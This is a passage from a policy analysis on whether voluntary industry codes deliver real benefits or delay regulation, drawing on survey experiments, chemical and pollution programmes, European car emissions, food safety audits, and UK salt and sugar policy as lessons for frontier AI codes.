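A pledge might also reduce demand for a law by making people more trusting. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), another survey, suggests that people who trust AI more may be less willing to accept government intervention. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Both results are correlational, so neither shows what would happen if a pledge raised trust.

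The finding about full participation may matter more for AI than for most industries. Few companies build frontier models, so a code can cover nearly all of them with perhaps a dozen signatures.

### From survey answers to legislation

All these experiments measure what people say shortly after reading a text. A real code operates for years, while firms advertise it, journalists report on breaches, and accidents change people's minds. Even a lasting change in public opinion might not affect the law. Research on American politics has found that elected officials respond more to interest groups and wealthy people than to average citizens. In a field experiment, Kalla (*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, 2018) found that most state legislators do not care about learning what the public thinks, and so misjudge it.

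A small drop in voters' support for binding rules may not affect what the legislature does, which would weaken the case against voluntary codes. But a code could forestall a law without changing any voter's mind, if it satisfies the officials who would write the law or the campaigners who would demand it.

Druckman and Valdes used a survey experiment with state legislators to test one way a voluntary code could weaken support for binding rules. They studied "private politics", in which people press companies directly instead of asking the government to act. When a constituent's message mentioned private politics, legislators of both parties engaged less with the constituent, and Republicans became less likely to take policy action. Druckman and Valdes's explanation is that legislators are less relevant and get less credit when companies change under direct pressure. A legislator could think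 that way even while knowing that a code is weak. The Republican result contrasts with evidence on the public, where voluntary action by single firms seems to make conservatives *more* favourable to a law.

Activists may matter even more than voters, because a code that persuades campaigners to stop campaigning can block a law that most voters still want. The drop in support among activists in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues is therefore more worrying than a similar drop among voters. However, activists may sensibly turn to another problem when an industry has made some progress on this one. Activists who report slightly less support for a ban in a survey also won't necessarily cancel a campaign.

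The evidence is thinnest for activists and officials. Kim and colleagues repeated the industry-wide experiment only with members of the public. They also point out that their studies provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts make firms more credible when they lobby regulators directly, or lead activists to campaign for changes at individual companies instead of for new laws. Their results give good reason to doubt that codes turn the public against regulation, but a code could still delay a law in either of these ways.

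## What did voluntary environmental programmes do?

Pollution records can sometimes show what a code does over ten years, which survey answers can't. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The rule applies whether or not a factory has signed a code, so researchers can compare members with non-members without relying on what members choose to disclose.

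Voluntary programmes are hard to evaluate because firms choose whether to join, a problem called self-selection. Suppose that ten of the thirty battery makers had ordered safer cells before their trade association wrote its code. Those ten sign because they don't have to change anything, and over the next three years their fires fall by half while everyone else's stay level. The code looks effective even though it achieved nothing. Self-selection can also make a useful code look useless, if the firms with the worst prospects are the ones that join. When researchers disagree about a programme, it is often because they have dealt with self-selection differently.

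### Responsible Care in the United States

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls also found that, except near the plants, people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful firm could suffer for a careless one. In October 1989, the American industry's main trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

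The American version specified activities but let firms decide what results to aim for. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could technically comply by using less office paper. Each firm graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member but had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

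King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release. They counted a plant as dirty if it released more than that. Firms with dirty plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were large firms and firms whose names business students recognised.

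Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after joining, which removes any permanent difference between firms. But this comparison relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study is therefore good evidence that the code did not speed up members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them.

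The industry's totals look much better, with toxicity-weighted emissions falling by nearly half over the period and falling faster after 1990. But firms outside the association accounted for the acceleration, while members kept cutting emissions at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards non-members. If so, the code had a real benefit that counts against it when members are compared with non-members.

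Their main explanation for the members' record is free-riding. Firms with poor records could join to hide among better ones, and any member could make less effort once joining had relieved the pressure on it. Without a code, each firm would have answered its critics in its own way, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences. Instead, good and bad firms could all point to the same logo. The data fit this account but can't establish motives. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

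Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection more directly, using 3,278 plants and data up to 2001. They looked for factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't otherwise affect the plant being studied. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, including its plant in Louisiana. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect emissions in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more when their owners have such reasons to join, membership is the likely cause.

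By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, roughly what the average plant cut in four years. The exact figure is uncertain, because the earlier version found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size, and increases of 7% to 9% in only some of its analyses. The method could also give a wrong estimate if Dow's engineers used what they learned in New Jersey at plants in Louisiana. But that would make the code look better than it was, so it can't explain the increase.

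The same researchers found a large benefit when they looked at accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which paired member plants with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year. One plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that firms have their own reasons to follow good safety advice, even if nobody checks, because accidents damage their equipment and make the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

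The association later tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to King and Lenox that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. From 2005 all members needed outside certification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal report that credited the research with helping Responsible Care fulfil its promise.

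Later evidence doesn't support that optimism. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no detectable effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies allowed for self-selection. The auditors were probably checking whether firms had set up management systems, rather than how much pollution those systems prevented. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) points out that outsiders can see the former but can't easily assess the latter.

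Responsible Care did not keep Congress from legislating. In November 1990, thirteen months after the code began, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new limits on toxic air pollution. According to Fraas and Egorenkov, in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, Congress hoped to repeat the success of earlier rules on toxic discharges into water. The amendments also required plants to plan for and prevent chemical accidents. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, discuss that rule alongside Responsible Care, which had already asked firms to assess their accident risks and prepare emergency plans. The code may have served as a first draft of the rule, but the resemblance doesn't prove it. Givel used confidential industry papers to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, it failed to stop the most important air pollution law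 of the period, though it may have softened the details or discouraged later rules.

### The 33/50 programme

In early 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. It aimed to cut national releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Those companies could drop out without penalty and did not have to set a numerical target, although more than 82% did.

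It is unclear how much regulatory threat the firms felt. Lyon and Maxwell interviewed EPA officials, none of whom mentioned threats as a reason for such programmes. They add that, by most accounts, the idea came from large polluters such as Dow and DuPont. The first published figures from the Toxics Release Inventory had embarrassed these firms, and they wanted public credit for cleaning up. But *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, a review from the American research institute Resources for the Future, lists perceived regulatory threats among firms' reasons for joining. The new Clean Air Act limits on many of the same chemicals were then on their way.

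The country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. However, reductions were counted from three years before the programme began, and an international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals. Between 1990 and 1996, members cut their releases by 59% and non-members cut theirs by 43%, which suggests that members would have made some of their cuts without the programme.

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, gave the programme almost that much credit. They studied 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995. Because firms chose whether to join, they first estimated how likely each was to do so, given its size, past releases, history with inspectors and other characteristics, then used the result to correct for hidden differences between members and non-members. They concluded that by 1995 the programme had cut members' releases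 by more than 45% of their 1990 level, with most of the effect coming in the first year.

That is a surprisingly large effect for a programme with no penalties. In the same sample, the average non-member cut its releases by about a third between 1991 and 1995, and the average member by about half. These averages give small firms the same weight as large ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the 45% estimate. Still, the estimate implies that members would have made little progress without the programme. That could be true if the firms that joined found it hard to cut releases, but the conclusion depends heavily on the statistical correction.

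Other researchers found a smaller effect. Khanna and Damon's earlier estimate was below 19%. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme. Innes and Sam, who also allowed for changes from year to year but studied a wider range of manufacturers, still found an effect. Resources for the Future mentions a study that left out the two chemicals covered by the treaty and found that joining raised members' emissions.

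Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, addressed self-selection differently. They studied only plants whose owners had joined the programme, which avoided comparing companies that wanted to join with companies that didn't. Some of these plants made their own commitments to the EPA, while others left it to head office. The 126 committed plants cut their releases by 46%, and the 1,908 others by 43%. After further adjustments, there was no significant link between a plant's commitment and its emissions. However, this test may understate the programme's effect, because if a company spread its promised reduction across all its plants, there would be no difference between them.

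The programme did at least change some members' behaviour. McGuire and colleagues studied about 12,000 plants and found that, while the programme lasted, members' plants were more likely to adopt almost every kind of pollution control. To account for self-selection, they made use of the EPA's having invited the 600 largest emitters first, and controlled for each company's earlier emissions. After the programme ended in 1995, members' extra effort to avoid creating waste faded, but they remained more likely to treat waste after creating it, the method the EPA liked least. The study measured whether plants used a method, not how much pollution it removed, which leaves the size of the effect unresolved.

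The 33/50 programme may also have weakened the enforcement of existing law. The EPA had said that members would get no relief from normal enforcement. Yet Innes and Sam estimate that, after allowing for members' lower releases, membership had by 1995 reduced inspections under the Clean Air Act by 26% to 37%, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. Firms that had recently faced enforcement were also more likely to join, which is consistent with hoping for gentler treatment. Innes and Sam regard the leniency as a reward that made the programme work. It may have done little harm, because they found no significant link between inspections and later releases of the 17 chemicals. But inspectors also look for other violations, and the study did not measure how many of those went undetected.

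The programme does not appear to have delayed a new law. Congress had passed the Clean Air Act amendments before the programme began, and the resulting limits on toxic air pollution took effect over the following decade. Firms may have joined because they would soon have to make many of the same cuts. That would explain why pollution also fell steeply at companies that never joined.

### Climate pledges in Germany and the United States

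German industry's 1995 climate declaration comes closest to an open deal in which industry adopts a voluntary code and the government holds back a law. As Börkey and Lévêque described, the government held off on two planned ordinances when industry promised to use energy more efficiently. Industry also hoped to avoid an energy tax. Helmut Kohl's government shelved the idea, and Germany introduced a tax only in April 1999, after a change of government. Manufacturers then paid a fifth of the standard rate.

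It is uncertain how much of this delay the declaration caused. Resources for the Future reports that industry made its original promises without any threat of regulation, which is hard to reconcile with Börkey and Lévêque's account. The Kohl government had also said it preferred a Europe-wide tax, so it might have waited for one even without a promise from industry. At most, the declaration postponed the tax by about four years. Manufacturers' low tax rate may have been the larger loss, but a government worried about exports could have granted it even without the declaration.

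The direct benefit was small. Industry had met most of its commitments by 2000, five years early, which suggests that they were easy. Cement was the only industry with records long enough for a proper test. Its fuel efficiency improved at about the same annual rate under the declaration as over the previous two decades. Comparing an industry with its own past avoids self-selection, because it doesn't matter which firms joined. But the comparison is valid only if the old trend would otherwise have continued. If cheap fuel savings were running out, keeping up the pace could have been an achievement. Under pressure from the government, industry later agreed to stricter goals, so the declaration also led to modestly tighter commitments over time.

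In the United States, Climate Challenge was a partnership between the Department of Energy and electricity companies, which chose their own commitments. There was no tax for it to head off, because the White House had already abandoned its energy tax. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) separated the companies that joined at the start from those that joined later. Members as a group did not cut their emissions significantly more than non-members, but the early joiners did more than the late ones, whose participation was largely symbolic.

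The two groups had different reasons to join. Early joiners were more visible, had closer ties to the trade association and faced more political pressure in their home states. By the time the late joiners arrived, the programme already had a reputation that they could share with little effort. Because state politics might push a company both to join and to cut emissions, Delmas and Montes-Sancho analysed the decision to join separately from the change in emissions. Their result means that some members can take the promise seriously even when the average result is disappointing. It also suggests that a code may get worse as it grows, even though broad membership weakened support for a law most in the survey experiments.

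The United States did not set a federal limit on carbon dioxide from existing power plants until 2015, and the Supreme Court suspended it the following year. Opposition in Congress to climate laws explains the delay far better than Climate Challenge does.

### The European carmakers' agreement

In the mid-1990s European governments wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The average in 1995 was about 186 grams. In 1998 the European carmakers' association offered to reach 140 grams by 2008, and the European Commission accepted, warning that it would propose a law if the industry fell short. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009.

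The agreement was strong for a voluntary code, with a numerical target, a deadline, nearly complete coverage and an explicit threat of regulation. Its weakness was that the target applied to the association as a whole and no carmaker had its own share to meet, so a firm that sold heavy, powerful cars could leave the effort to firms that sold small ones.

New cars averaged about 154 grams in 2008, roughly 70% of the way to the target. The agreement did not cause all of that improvement, since buyers were also switching to diesel and several countries put higher taxes on cars that used more fuel. Almost the entire industry had joined, so there were no comparable non-members to show what would have happened anyway, and therefore no comparison for self-selection to bias.

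By early 2007 the Commission had concluded that the industry would miss the target. It proposed a law that December, and the EU adopted it in April 2009. The law gave each manufacturer its own limit, based on an industry average of 130 grams. The limits began to apply gradually in 2012 and took full effect in 2015. A company that exceeded its limit faced fines of up to €95 per gram over the limit for every car sold.

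The evidence that the agreement delayed this law is fairly strong. The Commission had promised to wait and see, and the final test was ten years away. Average emissions also fell much faster once a law was in prospect, by about 3.5% a year from 2007 to 2015, compared with about 1.3% a year from 1995 to 2007. At the later rate, the industry would have achieved the entire earlier reduction in under five years. But high fuel prices and a recession also pushed buyers towards smaller cars after 2007. These figures also come from laboratory tests, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road widened considerably, so the law's real advantage was smaller than it looks.

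The agreement also made the law easier to write. The EU set up a system in 2000 to collect data on every new car's emissions and check the industry's progress. Legislators could later use the same measure and kind of data. They also corrected the agreement's main flaw by giving each firm its own limit. The industry's failure weakened its best argument against regulation, which helps explain why the law took only 16 months to pass.

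So the agreement probably both delayed a law and helped prepare for one. Whether the delay outweighed the preparation depends on when a law would otherwise have come. If the EU was ready to act around 2000, it lost several years of faster progress. If carmakers and their governments could have blocked a law until the middle of the decade, the agreement brought some improvement in the meantime and led to a better law. The binding target was stricter than the agreement's 140 grams, which counts against the idea that the agreement simply set a ceiling for the law. But it was still weaker than the 120 grams that governments had wanted before the agreement, and it came at least five years later.

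### Direct benefit and delay

The direct benefits in these cases are mostly modest, and wider reviews found the same. Across the programmes that Resources for the Future examined, effects ranged from nothing to 28%, the figure for 33/50. Effects for energy and climate programmes were below 10%, and typically about 5%. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) describes an analysis by Darnall and Sides that pooled nine studies of voluntary programmes and found their results disappointing. Darnall explained that firms outside a programme may set themselves harder goals than participants do.

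Threats and rewards mattered, but they affected each firm's effort less than the bargaining models might suggest. In Denmark, energy-intensive firms that signed an agreement got back almost all of their energy tax, and had to repay it if they broke the agreement. Estimates of the resulting energy savings range from 2% to 8%. Climate Wise, an American programme that offered only free advice, had little or no effect on fuel use. Resources for the Future concludes that stronger incentives raised participation much more than they raised what each participant achieved. A serious regulatory threat may therefore improve a code mainly by bringing in firms that would otherwise stay out.

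The evidence on delay is much thinner, partly because of how researchers measure success. Most of the American studies compare members with non-members. A binding rule would have applied to both groups, so if a code delays one, both go on polluting and the difference between them stays the same. A study could correctly find that a code cut its members' emissions by 10% and miss that the delayed rule would have cut far more across the industry. Detecting that loss requires a history of what governments were about to do. Such histories make a delay plausible in Germany and likely for European cars, where officials had agreed to wait while industry tried voluntary measures. They give little reason to suspect one in the American toxics programmes, where Congress legislated anyway, or in Climate Challenge, where the proposed tax had already failed.

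## What did voluntary codes do in food safety and public health?

In September 2006, bagged spinach from California carried a dangerous strain of *E. coli* that made 204 people ill and killed three, according to Perishable News' *The California Leafy Greens Industry Provides An Example* (2017). Shops and restaurants removed all bagged spinach, so growers with clean fields lost sales too. According to USDA Economic Research Service's *Outbreak Linked to Spinach Forces Reassessment of Food Safety Practices*, many growers had already adopted voluntary guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some large buyers insisted on audits, but no law required anyone to check that growers followed the guidelines.

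In 2007 the industry responded with the California Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement. Its members are handlers, the companies that buy greens from farms and ship them. Signing is voluntary, but a handler that signs must ship only greens grown to the agreement's standards and accept audits by state inspectors, who can arrive at random and unannounced. By 2009 the agreement covered more than 110 companies that shipped 99% of the state's leafy greens, according to Food Safety News' *LGMA Policing 99 Percent of Market* (2009).

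Farmers, shippers, scientists and officials worked out the field practices together, according to California LGMA's *About Us*. The practices cover irrigation water, manure and compost, animals near the fields, and workers' hygiene. Members pay for the audits but can't choose a lenient inspector. A handler that doesn't correct serious violations can lose its certification, and with it many of its customers, because large buyers insist on certified greens.

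This code is much stronger than most of the environmental programmes. Its weakest feature is that a board drawn from the handlers approves changes to the standards. Growers share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal, but the inspections make it harder for a careless grower to go unnoticed.

### Template or ceiling?

The agreement may have prevented a state law. In 2007 California's legislature considered bills that would have put leafy greens under mandatory state rules. The industry opposed them and promoted the agreement instead, and the bills failed. They might have failed anyway, because farmers have a lot of political influence in California.

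The agreement did not stop federal legislation. In January 2011 the Food Safety Modernization Act required the FDA to set binding standards for growing fruit and vegetables. The FDA issued the resulting produce rule in November 2015, nine years after the spinach outbreak, and routine inspections of large farms began only in 2019.

The produce rule covers the same hazards as the agreement, but the FDA didn't necessarily copy them, because its own guidance had listed them in 1998. For irrigation water, for example, the rule's original version set a limit of 126 harmless *E. coli* per 100 millilitres, averaged over several samples, as a warning sign of contamination. The agreement already used that number, but both had taken it from a federal standard for swimming water.

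The agreement more clearly showed that farms could test their water, keep records and tolerate inspections. It also gave its members a reason to want a law, since they were paying for precautions that growers elsewhere could skip. The big produce associations supported federal rules for every farm and objected when Congress exempted many small ones. The Department of Agriculture had been planning a national version of the agreement, but dropped it in 2013 because the FDA's binding rule would cover the same practices.

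Later outbreaks exposed gaps in the standards. In spring 2018, romaine lettuce from around Yuma, Arizona, where growers have a sister agreement with much the same rules, made 210 people ill and killed five. The FDA found the outbreak strain in an irrigation canal that ran past a large cattle feedlot. Romaine from California caused further outbreaks in the autumns of 2018 and 2019, with 62 and 167 known cases. We can't tell from these outbreaks whether the agreements had reduced the risk, because there is no good comparison group. Genetic sequencing lets investigators link cases that they would once have missed, so a rise in recorded outbreaks needn't mean that contamination has increased.

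The response to the outbreaks is better evidence about a ceiling effect. The growers' agreements tripled the minimum distance between fields and large feedlots, from 400 to 1,200 feet. In 2019 they began requiring farms to treat surface water before spraying it on crops close to harvest. California LGMA promised in its 2025 annual report to tighten the water standards again. Meanwhile the FDA repeatedly postponed its own water-testing requirements, and in 2024 it replaced them with a requirement that each farm assess its own water every year.

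The law ended up requiring less than the code, probably because it has to work for every crop and for farms with far less money. The code therefore did not cap what the law required. The water limit, which growers and officials both relied on for years, is the best candidate for such a cap, but it came from an older federal standard, not from the code.

### Private audits

Food manufacturers, shops and restaurants in the United States typically require their suppliers to get a safety certificate from a private auditor, and the supplier pays for the audit. Lytton and McAllister (2014), in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, argue that this arrangement rewards auditors for being less rigorous. Suppliers want the cheapest certificate that their customers will accept, and auditors want the suppliers' business.

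In the best-known case, the American Institute of Baking, a large auditing organisation, rated Peanut Corporation of America's Georgia plant "superior" in 2008. The plant was badly maintained and had a serious rodent problem, according to Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third Party Food Safety Audits* (2014). Within months, salmonella in the company's products had made nearly 700 people ill and probably killed at least nine. Associated Press (2009) reported these figures along with a congressional hearing on the private inspections.

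Peanut Corporation had hired its own inspectors. According to Marler Clark's *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors*, the institute earned nearly half its income from audits and also sold training classes, which some of the company's employees attended. Kellogg relied on the institute's ratings and bought the peanuts. Nestlé had sent its own people to inspect the company's plants and rejected it as a supplier.

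The same thing happened with melons. On 25 July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, a score of 96% and another "superior" rating. The first illness came days later, according to Marler's *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak*. The melons carried listeria, a bacterium that is especially dangerous to old people, and the outbreak killed at least 30 of the 146 people known to have fallen ill.

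Jensen Farms had also paid for its audit. A year earlier, the same auditing firm had scored the farm 95% despite finding "several major and minor deficiencies", according to Food Poisoning Bulletin. The owners then asked how to improve, and partly on an auditor's advice they bought second-hand equipment previously used for potatoes. The FDA later named that equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak (CIDRAP, *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*). Congressional investigators found that the auditors either did not know the FDA's safety guidance or ignored it (Gaffney, 2012, *Congress Slams Third-party Food Facility Audits*). Marler says auditing companies defend themselves by pointing out that they do only the type of audit the customer orders.

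People investigated these cases because they ended in disaster. An egg producer also received high marks shortly before an outbreak in 2010, but even three failures among many thousands of audits don't show how often a high score is wrong. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on these cases, though. Lytton and McAllister call the conflict of interest a structural feature of any system in which the audited firm pays for the audit, and they give environmental audits and securities ratings as other examples.

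An audit can be slightly informative and still do harm. Suppose a supermarket has 100 suppliers, 10 of them dangerous, and a lenient auditor certifies every supplier except two of the dangerous ones. The audit helps the supermarket drop those two, but its own inspectors would have caught six of the ten. If the certificates falsely reassure the supermarket and it stops using its inspectors, it buys from eight dangerous suppliers instead of four. Shoppers seldom see the audits, so they are relying on a judgement they don't know about.

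Private auditors also have no power to stop production or condemn food, as Food Safety News points out, so a certificate can't make up for a missing public inspector. The 2011 Act set up a system for the FDA to recognise bodies that accredit private auditors, but it applies to imported food. An American packing house like Jensen's can still choose and pay the firm that grades it, while a Californian lettuce handler must accept whichever inspector the state sends.

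### The Public Health Responsibility Deal

When a code fails to prevent contamination, the failure eventually becomes visible as an outbreak. Too much salt or sugar does its damage over decades, and nobody can trace a stroke to a particular loaf. Firms that break a promise to make food healthier are therefore unlikely to be exposed by an obvious disaster.

The British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in England in 2011. Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, said that working with business would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Companies and other organisations chose from about forty pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. They wrote a plan for each pledge and reported their progress once a year. Companies faced no penalty for breaking a pledge or staying out. By the last count, 776 organisations had signed up.

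*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) drew together several years of evaluations. Of the 21 people on the Deal's main oversight group, 16 came from industry and one was an academic. Six health organisations refused to sign the alcohol pledges. Most pledges offered customers information or encouragement, which are among the weakest ways to change what people eat and drink. The food pledges left out higher prices, limits on marketing and cuts in sugar, for which the evidence was much better.

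The researchers also compared companies' plans and reports with what those companies were already doing, to judge which actions the Deal was likely to have brought about.

| Area | Share of actions that the Deal may have prompted |
|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Exercise | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

These shares are judgements based on companies' own patchy reports, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but they fit what participants said in private. One business representative guessed that 99% of the pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway". Some companies complained that competitors could free-ride by staying out, avoiding the costs and still benefiting from the industry's better image. A few in the food industry said in the press that they would have preferred regulation.

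Knai and colleagues conclude that the Deal achieved little for public health and may have made improvements harder for a while. They add that it may have been a success for the companies, because it persuaded the government that they were part of the solution and in some cases delayed regulation. The evidence that the direct benefit was small is fairly good. The evidence for delay is weaker, because the evaluations did not examine which laws ministers would otherwise have passed.

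### Did the Deal slow the fall in salt?

Researchers have claimed that the Deal's approach to salt made people ill. When the Deal began, a more demanding salt programme was already running. The Food Standards Agency, an independent public body, had set salt targets in 2006 for 85 types of food. It tracked the results in both products and people, and ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies fell short. Between 2004 and 2011, salt fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits, according to Magnusson and Reeve. The Deal kept the agency's targets for 2012 but gave industry more say over later ones, and it relied on companies to report their own progress.

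In 2019 Anthony Laverty of Imperial College London and colleagues estimated how this change had affected salt intake. They used national surveys in which people collected all their urine for 24 hours, the most reliable way to measure how much salt a population eats. They fitted one trend to the years up to 2010 and another to 2011–2014. Between the two periods, the yearly fall in daily intake slowed from 0.20 grams to 0.11 grams for men and from 0.12 grams to 0.07 grams for women.

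They then ran both trends through a computer model of the English population, in which eating more salt raises blood pressure and, some years later, leads to more disease. In the model, the slower decline led to about 9,900 more cases of heart disease and stroke and 1,500 more cases of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018 than if the old decline had continued in a straight line. If nothing changed, they projected another 26,000 cases of heart disease and stroke and 3,800 of stomach cancer by 2025.

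The most doubtful assumption is that salt intake would have kept falling in a straight line without the Deal. In *Relaxed UK salt policy tied to more heart disease, cancers* (Rapaport, 2019), Dariush Mozaffarian, a nutrition researcher at Tufts University, said that companies had already made many of the easier cuts by 2012, so the old pace was unlikely to last. Laverty's team had tested a version of this objection by assuming that the decline would have flattened gradually without the Deal. This lowered their estimate of extra cases from 9,900 to 6,100 and their projection of future cases from 26,000 to 14,000.

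Other specialists gave their views in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*. Alun Hughes of University College London found the assumption plausible but impossible to verify. Tom Sanders of King's College London thought the benefits looked far too large for such a modest change in salt, and doubted the link with stomach cancer. Tracy Parker of the British Heart Foundation said this kind of study can't show *why* the decline slowed.

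Studies disagree about when the decline in salt intake slowed. Ashford, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *National Diet and Nutrition Survey*, analysed the official urine surveys up to 2018/19 and found a significant drop between 2005/06 and 2008/09, then no change for ten years. That would mean progress stopped at least two years before the Deal. But the 2023 study described in Queen Mary University of London's *Increased salt intake in England from 2014-18* found that intake fell until 2014, three years into the Deal, and then rose. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* estimates from food diaries that intake fell by 16% between 2008/09 and 2016/17, mostly because manufacturers changed their recipes, although diaries are poor at capturing the salt that people add themselves.

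| Analysis | Before the Deal | Under the Deal and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Laverty's team | Steady fall | About half as fast, to 2014 |
| Ashford and colleagues | Fall until 2008/09, then flat | Flat to 2018/19 |
| Queen Mary University of London | Fall | Fall until 2014, then a rise |

The surveys are too small to settle this. Between 2011 and 2014, the gap between Laverty's two trends for men grows to only about 0.27 grams a day. Ashford and colleagues designed the 2018/19 survey, with 596 adults, to detect a change of about 0.5 grams. A few unusual samples in one year could change when progress seems to stop.

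The estimate of thousands of extra cases therefore assumes that the Deal caused the slowdown, which it may not have. It also compares the Deal with the agency's earlier targets, which were voluntary too, rather than with having no code. If Laverty's team is right, the government did harm by replacing a strong code, backed by outside monitoring and the threat of regulation, with a weak one. An advocate who asks only whether a new code is better than no code could miss this kind of loss.

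### Sugar: a voluntary target and a levy

In 2016 the British government announced a levy on sugary soft drinks and a voluntary programme to cut sugar in food. The levy took effect in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence on those with 8 grams or more. The voluntary programme asked companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's sugar intake, such as biscuits, cereals, cakes and chocolate. Officials published each category's progress, and ministers promised to consider other measures if companies made too little progress.

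The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) gives the final results for shop-bought products. The figure for total sugar in drinks comes from *Outcomes of sugar reduction policies* (Hashem, Burt and colleagues, 2024).

| Change from 2015 to 2020 | Drinks under the levy | Foods in the voluntary programme |
|---|---|---|
| Average sugar content | −46% | −3.5% |
| Total sugar sold | −34% | +7% |
| Volume sold | +21% | +8% |

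Under the voluntary programme, average sugar content in restaurants, cafés and takeaways fell by only 0.2% between 2017 and 2020. Among shop-bought foods, supermarkets cut the sugar in their own brands by 6.3%, while branded manufacturers cut theirs by 1%. Sugar fell by 14.9% in breakfast cereals and by 0.9% in chocolate.

The voluntary programme may even have discouraged some companies from cutting sugar in their existing products. Hashem and colleagues describe companies that launched a version of a product with 30% less sugar and sold it alongside the original. These companies then had a reason not to cut sugar in the original, because the new version could no longer have been sold as having 30% less. Under the levy, by contrast, a company saved money by getting its main product under the threshold, and its competitors faced the same charge.

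The levy clearly caused some of the fall in sugar from soft drinks, but some of it would have happened anyway. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* notes that Tesco and Asda had already announced that they would cut the sugar in their soft drinks. *Estimated changes in free sugar consumption* allows for the trend before the levy was announced and still finds that children were getting about 3 grams a day less sugar from soft drinks a year after the levy began.

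Its advantage over a voluntary target is harder to measure, because sugar is easier to replace in drinks than in foods. A manufacturer can replace the sugar in lemonade with a sweetener, but sugar also gives a biscuit its bulk and texture, and a chocolate bar without it needs a new recipe. The data on foods are also imperfect. The last year includes the first six months of the pandemic, when people bought more food to eat at home, which probably accounts for some of the rise in total sugar. For about 7% of products in some categories, officials reused the previous year's figures, which would hide any recent improvement.

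Milk drinks are a closer comparison. The levy exempted bottled milkshakes and iced coffees, and in 2018 the government added them to the voluntary programme. Their sugar content fell by 29.7% between 2017 and 2020, an average of about 11% a year, which is almost as fast as in the drinks under the levy. The measures differ slightly because the figure for milk drinks excludes milk's natural sugar. The sugar content of fruit juices, which have no added sugar to remove, fell by less than 3%.

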